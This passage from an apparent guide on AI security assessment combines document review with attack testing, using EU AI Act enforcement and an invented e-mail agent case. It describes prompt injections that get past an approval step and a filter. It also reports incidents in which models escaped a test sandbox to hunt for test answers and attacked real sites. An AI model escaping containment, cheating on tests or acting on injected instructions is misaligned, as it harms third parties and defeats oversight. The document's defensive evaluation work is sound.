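An auditor or notified body also needs to know what good security consists of. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards organisations, attempts to define this in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223. According to HTN's *New ETSI standard outlines baseline cyber security requirements for AI models* (2026), the standard has 13 principles and covers a system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The threats it addresses include poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection.

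A list of requirements does not settle what evidence is enough to show that a company meets them. One assessor could accept a written procedure for dealing with prompt injection while another requires testing with actual injections, and both might certify compliance with the same standard. A conformity assessment is meant to settle which evidence is needed, and ETSI has one planned, TS 104 216, which Wired-Gov described in January 2026 as still in development. Until assessors have an agreed method, a buyer told that a product "complies with EN 304 223" should ask who checked and how.

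### Why regulators start with documents

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission always starts with requests for information, though investigations may follow. The Commission has practical reasons for this order. Its AI Office has about 125 staff, and it wrote to more than 30 companies within a month of getting its powers. UK AISI spent months on the biological safeguards of a single company. If the Commission had tried to test everything, it would have reached very few of those 30 companies.

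In the July regulation, the Commission also says that it must state in advance exactly what access it wants, for reasons of legal certainty and proportionality. Similar reasoning favours requiring documents, because a company can know beforehand whether it has written the required report, but not whether some future attacker will succeed. Since Davies's team has jailbroken every model it has tried, a law that forbade all successful jailbreaks would forbid every current model. If the law instead set a maximum success rate, companies and regulators would argue about how strong the attackers had to be.

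The Illinois law lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as grounds for restricting what auditors may copy or take away. A stolen report can embarrass a company, but anyone who steals a model's weights can try attacks on the model without being monitored.

Regnier also told AFP that the rules had already forced AI companies to hand over information, but he declined to say what it was, so outsiders can't judge how useful it has been. Still, documents can reveal faults, and a binding request may get replies from companies that ignored the AI Agent Index researchers.

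### Paper compliance

Critics fear that companies will document their security well even when it is inadequate. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to become able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. They also want it to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years".

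The Commission rejects the charge. According to Cornelißen, Regnier said of the Act in September, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore." Yet Virkkunen provided good evidence for the critics. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

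A company's failure to notice a problem is more serious than dishonesty, which fines can discourage, because no request for documents will produce a record of something the company never noticed. The worst incidents of the summer began when agents did things in tests that their developers had not expected, so a file written beforehand could hardly have described them. A reviewer might have found weaknesses in the test environment's design, but someone would have had to try to escape to find out whether it could contain the agents. Other documents also become inaccurate without any bad intent, as Shi and colleagues found with tool descriptions.

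*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying Euronews, suggests that the Commission has noticed the problem. It says that the AI Office requested more documents from OpenAI and Anthropic under Article 91 because those the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission could reasonably repeat such requests only a limited number of times before turning to Article 92.

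The argument from scale is convincing for the thousands of companies that will sell high-risk systems. It is much weaker for the most capable general-purpose models, because only a handful of companies make them, and Touzet wants regulators to concentrate on those. It is weaker still in Illinois, where the law's thresholds exclude all other companies and the companies covered pay for their own audits. Confidentiality is a reason to control how testers work, but not to do without them. Testers could work on the developer's premises, as Casper and colleagues suggested and as Illinois already allows companies to require of auditors.

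The AI Office's lack of staff is harder to overcome. AP reported in July that the office was adding 38 people, but Benifei still thinks it has far too few for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says it needs more technical expertise. Outside evaluators could supply some of that expertise. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". In these, independent evaluators would work inside an AI company for an extended period, with an employee's access to its models, staff and documents. The AI Office is asking experts how long the evaluators should stay, who should judge their qualifications, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact what they publish.

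## How to combine the two in one assessment

When an evaluator has both the documents and the product, it is better to use the findings from each method to guide the other than to have separate teams work independently and combine their reports at the end. Trail of Bits, for example, used a threat model to plan its attacks on Comet. With separate teams, testers would spend days working out which sources an agent reads when they could have looked at a diagram, and reviewers would never find out which of their suspicions were right.

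Suppose that an electricity company wants to buy an agent that answers customers' e-mails. (The company, the agent and all the results about them are invented.) The agent reads each message, looks up the customer's record and drafts a reply. The vendor's documents contain four claims about security:

- An employee approves every e-mail before the agent sends it.
- The agent can open only the record of the customer it is answering.
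- A filter blocks 99% of prompt injections.
- The vendor keeps logs of the agent's actions for 90 days.

### Do the methods find different flaws?

Reading documents and attacking the system don't find the same flaws, so the electricity company can't simply choose the cheaper method. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary software, where researchers have applied several methods to the same program.

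Austin's *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011) includes a study with Laurie Williams of two medical record systems. The study compares static scanning, an automated attack tool, manual attacks that follow a written plan, and manual attacks guided by the tester's instinct and experience. Almost no individual flaw turned up under more than one technique. Static scanning found the most coding mistakes, while planned manual attacks found the most design flaws, such as a missing login check. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013), by Austin and colleagues, adds a third system and reports similar results.

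*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code.

| Technique | Flaws found | Found by no other technique | Flaws found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanning | 823 | 822 | 1.17 |
| Unplanned manual attacks | 185 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Planned manual attacks | 37 | 11 | 0.69 |
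| Automated attacks | 23 | 13 | 0.55 |

Attacks found only one of the 823 flaws that static scanning found. Scanning found the most flaws, but the researchers rated 233 of them less severe than the tools had, and the unplanned attacks found more severe ones. Planned attacks found relatively few flaws but covered nine of the ten categories in a standard list of web security risks, compared with seven for each of the other techniques.

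A scanner is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner compared the two on nine versions of the same small website, each written by a different professional team in 30 hours. Finifter read the code, and an automated tool attacked the sites. He found 71 flaws and the tool found 39, with only 19 in common.

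Of the 20 flaws he missed, eight resembled flaws he had caught elsewhere in the same program, so he probably knew what to look for and overlooked them. Another eight were in ready-made code that he had not reviewed. He may have lacked the knowledge to spot the remaining four. Testing therefore caught some flaws that he had overlooked, as well as flaws in code he had not reviewed.

These studies, like the experiments with agent add-ons, compared attacks with reading code, not with reading security documents. The case for combining attack testing with document review of AI products depends on these comparisons and on individual cases, such as CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT Agent.

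### Turning documents into claims

Security documents mix promises, descriptions and advertising. The evaluator should copy out every statement that would matter if it were false, and reword it to be specific enough to disprove. "Industry-leading protection" is too vague to disprove, so the evaluator should either drop it or ask the vendor what it means. For each claim, the evaluator should also record the document's date and the product version it describes.

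Even the clearest of the four claims needs to be more precise, since "every e-mail" might or might not include automatic receipts. The 99% claim is much vaguer, because it doesn't specify which attacks the vendor tried, how many times, or whether anyone adapted them to the filter.

The vendor chose what its documents cover, so the evaluator also needs a list of what the buyer wants to prevent. The electricity company worries that a stranger could get the agent to change the bank details in a customer's record. None of the documents mentions this, but the evaluator still lists it as a question with no matching claim from the vendor.

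### Choosing a method for each claim

US government agencies can use NIST Special Publication 800-53A to check security controls. An early edition, *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems*, is for checking whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can meet the first two criteria and fail the third. The approval button may exist, and no e-mail may ever leave without someone pressing it, but employees may still approve harmful e-mails.

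The manual uses the three methods that Scarfone and colleagues described in 2008 and calls them examine, interview and test. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*, a summary of part of the current edition, assessors should choose a method because it suits the objective, not because it is convenient. Reading is usually the most convenient method, so an evaluator who ignores this advice may tick off four claims simply by finding four sentences that support them.

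For an AI product, it helps to split examination into reading descriptions and inspecting the actual configuration:

| Claim | Reading can show | Inspecting the configuration can show | Testing can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | Whether the vendor admits any exceptions | Whether any e-mail can leave without approval | Whether employees notice a harmful draft |
| One customer's record | Which component should enforce the limit | Which records the agent's database key opens | Whether the limit holds against improper requests |
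| 99% filter | Which attacks the vendor used, and when | Which inputs pass through the filter | How often new attacks succeed |
| 90-day logs | What the vendor promises to record | When the system deletes each log | Whether an attack leaves a usable record |

Every row should include interviews. They are most useful when two pieces of evidence conflict, because an engineer can often quickly explain a discrepancy that a reviewer couldn't resolve in a day.

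Under the manual, assessors also decide how thorough to be. *800-53a*, a set of notes on the manual, defines depth as the rigour and level of detail of the work. Coverage is how much of the system the work includes. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?* explains that organisations should use their risk assessments to decide how much rigour they need.

According to NIST, even basic coverage requires a representative sample by type and by number within each type. If the agent sends replies, receipts and payment reminders, 500 replies are not a representative sample of its e-mails. The evaluator might learn more from ten of each. The evaluator chooses the depth of testing separately. A shallow test of the record limit would use an ordinary customer's e-mails, while a deep one would use knowledge of the database and the agent's instructions.

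### Where to attack first

Evaluators should spend testing time on the claims that would do the most harm if false and have the least support. They can usually rank the claims roughly rather than score both factors from one to five and multiply them, since the scores would be guesses.

The record limit is the first priority for the electricity company, because a stranger could obtain other people's addresses and payment histories if it fails, and the only evidence for it is one sentence in a brochure. Approval comes second, and the filter matters less if those two protections hold, because an injection that gets through can then do little damage. The evaluator has ten days for testing and gives three to the record limit, three to approval and two to the filter. Two days can show that the filter is weak, but not that it blocks 99% of new attacks.

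After each attack, the testers look for it in the logs. This tests the logging in almost no extra time, so the schedule doesn't need separate days for it.

The evaluator reserves the last two days for attacks that no document suggested. In Elder and colleagues' study, unplanned manual attacks found about three times as many flaws per hour as planned ones. Unplanned attacks can also find flaws that the document review missed. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) started with 1,355 short Python programs, of which 654 passed two static scanners. A language model read these 654 and suspected flaws in 235. An agent then attacked only the suspected flaws and obtained full or partial evidence that 95 of the programs were exploitable. It did not attack the other 419 programs, so it could not find any flaws the model had missed in them.

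Reading made the attacks efficient here, since about 40% of the suspected programs yielded such evidence. But nobody attacked the other 419 programs, so we don't know how many flaws the reader missed. Likewise, an evaluator who tests only what the reviewers suspect can't tell how many flaws they missed in the rest of a product. The same language model did both the reading and the attacking, and may have overlooked the same kinds of flaws in each. The programs came from collections of insecure or risky code, so the rates don't apply to commercial products.

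### Checking the test environment

*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) explains that testers agree the limits of an attack in advance and usually attack a copy of the system. For the electricity company, the vendor sets up a copy with invented customers and states that the copy can't send e-mail to the outside world. That statement is also a security claim, so somebody should check it before the attacks begin.

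Several incidents in 2026 show why the two should be combined. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they were taking a test of their hacking ability in what OpenAI (2026) called a "highly isolated environment". Its only permitted connection was to an internal service for installing software. The models got through that service to the internet, then looked for the test's answers in Hugging Face's systems. A reviewer could have seen the connection and asked what would happen if the service failed to contain the models, but it took an attack to show that this could happen.

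CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes two other incidents with different causes. At Irregular, a private testing company, a configuration mistake gave models access to the public internet, where they attacked a real site that they took for part of the exercise. Inspecting the configuration could have prevented this. UK AISI deliberately gave its models internet access instead of isolating them, and in 10 of 122 runs they took 19 malicious actions, some directed at real people. A reviewer of the test plan could have questioned the decision to allow internet access, although AISI had not expected such severe behaviour.

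These tests measured hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards off, so testing an e-mail agent is much less dangerous. But the agent could still send alarming messages to real customers. Before attacking, the testers try to send an e-mail from the copy to an outside address of their own and confirm that it doesn't arrive. They also check that the copy holds no keys to real accounts, and agree on who will watch the test and be able to stop it.

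The evaluator also compares the copy's configuration with the real product's and records every difference, including the block on outgoing e-mail.

### When the evidence conflicts

When two pieces of evidence conflict, the evaluator should first check that they concern the same version of the system and answer the same question. This resolves many conflicts before the evaluator has to decide which evidence to believe.

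Both methods initially support the approval claim: the architecture description shows an approval step, and in the first tests on the test copy, no reply is sent until an employee presses the button. But the configuration exempts "routine confirmations". The vendor's product manager explains in an interview that employees had complained about approving hundreds of receipts. The testers then find that an injection can get the agent to label a full reply as a routine confirmation, so it is sent without approval and the claim is false as written. The vendor limits the exemption to one fixed sentence that the model can't change, and the testers repeat the attack to confirm that it now fails.

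The evaluator still doesn't know whether requiring employees' approval stops harmful drafts. With management's permission, the testers use the test copy to slip 20 harmful drafts into the company's normal work, and employees approve seven. The vendor can't solve this alone. The electricity company may have to give its staff fewer drafts per hour, or have the software highlight personal data in each one.

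The evaluator should treat the record limit as unenforced, even though testing gives more reassuring evidence than document review. The testers make 150 attempts to obtain another customer's data, and all fail. However, the agent's database key opens every record, and only an instruction to the model limits the agent to one customer's records.

The vendor replaces the key with a temporary one that gives access to a single record. The testers bypass the model and use this key to request other records, and the database rejects the requests. A few attempts are enough this time because the database applies a fixed rule. The evaluator also sees that the new key can read records but not change them, which answers the company's question about bank details without another attack.

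In the vendor's test report, the filter blocked 990 of 1,000 attacks from a public collection. The testers adapt their attacks to the filter and get past it in 9 of 15 scenarios. Both results are correct, but averaging them would be meaningless. The evaluator reports both, along with the product version and how much time and knowledge the attackers had, and advises the company not to rely on the filter to protect customer data.

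The evidence about the logs is more confusing. The vendor's policy is to keep logs for 90 days, and the system is configured to delete them after 30, but an engineer produces an entry from 80 days ago. The engineer explains that a separate archive keeps the time and recipient of each e-mail for a year, but not the text that the agent read. After 30 days, the company could tell that a suspicious e-mail had been sent, but not what had caused it. The vendor extends the setting to 90 days. The evaluator can confirm the new setting immediately, but has to wait until the first logs are nearly 90 days old to confirm that the system keeps them.

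### From a finding back to the documents

Six of the nine successful attacks on the filter arrived in attachments. The testers could report this and let the vendor extend the filter to attachments, but they would learn more by finding out why the filter didn't already cover them.

The reviewers find a list of the filter's inputs, which includes the body of each e-mail but not attachments. The vendor wrote the list before the agent could open attachments and never updated it. Any other source that the vendor added later may have the same problem. The reviewers find two such sources on the current data-flow diagram, calendar invitations and a notes field in each customer's record. The testers' attack works through an invitation but not through the notes field, which only employees can edit. The first successful attack has led the team to a second, and to a fault in how the vendor makes changes.

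Searching for similar flaws in this way would probably have helped Finifter, since eight of the flaws he missed resembled ones he had already found. The search also changes the repair, because the vendor now extends the filter to both sources and adds a rule that nobody may connect a new source to the agent without checking the filter. The evaluator adds this rule to the list as a new claim that has no evidence yet.

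### How much the buyer should trust the result

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, proposes a way to state how much confidence an audit deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI developers:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; black-box access to one system and some inside information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; systems that the company has not disclosed | $300,000–$600,000 |
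| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to internals, unredacted safety arguments, interviews in several departments | Problems in areas that the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
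| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier systems and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 would be achievable within months, and that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

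At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they still use its documents to plan their work, but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. For example, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. An AAL-2 audit is close to the procedure for the e-mail agent, on a much larger scale. An AAL-1 audit could easily have accepted the promise of 90-day logs.

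The electricity company won't spend a million dollars on checking an e-mail agent, and the levels are meant for audits of whole AI developers. The company can still apply the idea behind the levels by asking the evaluator to state, for each conclusion, what they accepted without checking.

A high level of access matters most when auditors find no flaws. A successful theft proves a flaw at any level of access, but failing to find a way to steal a record is much stronger evidence of security if the auditors could examine anything.

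### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Buyers want to know how many flaws remain. When two methods have examined the same system, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate. If review of the e-mail agent found 12 flaws and testing found 8, with 4 on both lists, together they found 12 + 8 − 4 = 16 different flaws.

Testing found 4 of the 12 flaws that review had found, or one third. If testing finds a third of all flaws, its 8 flaws are a third of the total:

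8 ÷ (4/12) = 24

There would then be about 24 flaws, 8 of them still unseen. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of the next catch has marks.

The estimate assumes that testers are equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the reviewers found it. This assumption fails when the two methods are good at finding different kinds of flaw. Suppose a product has 20 flaws, 10 visible mainly in documents and 10 mainly in behaviour. Reviewers find nine of the first ten and one of the others, while testers do the reverse. If two flaws are found by both teams, the estimate is 10 × 10 ÷ 2 = 50, although the product has only 20 flaws and the teams have already found 18 of them.

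The formula can give absurd results on real data. In Elder and colleagues' study, static scanning found 823 flaws and unplanned manual attacks found 185, with one in common. The formula therefore estimates a total of 152,255 flaws, or about one for every 26 lines of code. Finifter and Wagner's totals give a more believable estimate of 146, but 18 of their 19 shared flaws were in one of the nine programs. The formula gives 35 flaws for that program alone and 738 for the other eight together.

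Underestimating the number of flaws is more dangerous than overestimating it. If both teams find the same ten obvious flaws and miss every subtle one, the formula gives a total of ten, with none left to find.

Combining the methods well makes the estimate of unseen flaws less reliable, because reviewers who tell testers where to look increase the overlap between the two teams' findings. An evaluator who wants the estimate should collect both teams' lists before they share any findings. Even then, "8 unseen" is at best a reason to keep looking, and the evaluator should not report it as the number of flaws left.

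### Reporting what nobody examined

A list of specific gaps is more useful to the buyer than an estimated number of flaws. For the e-mail agent, it might look like this:

| Not examined | Reason | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| E-mails in languages other than English | The testers worked only in English | Assume that the filter doesn't work on them |
| Origin of the model's training data | The vendor rents the model and has no records | Ask the model's developer |
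| Access by the vendor's staff to stored e-mails | The vendor declined to answer | Assume that any of them can read the e-mails |
| Actual retention of logs for 90 days | The vendor has only just changed the setting | Ask for an 89-day-old log entry when one should exist |

Each entry gives its reason because different reasons call for different responses. For example, the company can pay for tests in other languages, but it may decide not to buy from a vendor that won't say who can read its customers' e-mails.

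*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. If the vendor replaces the agent's language model, the filter's test results are no longer valid, because the new model may respond differently to the attacks that get through. The test of the temporary database key remains valid as long as the vendor hasn't changed the key or the database's rules, so the evaluator only needs to check those again.
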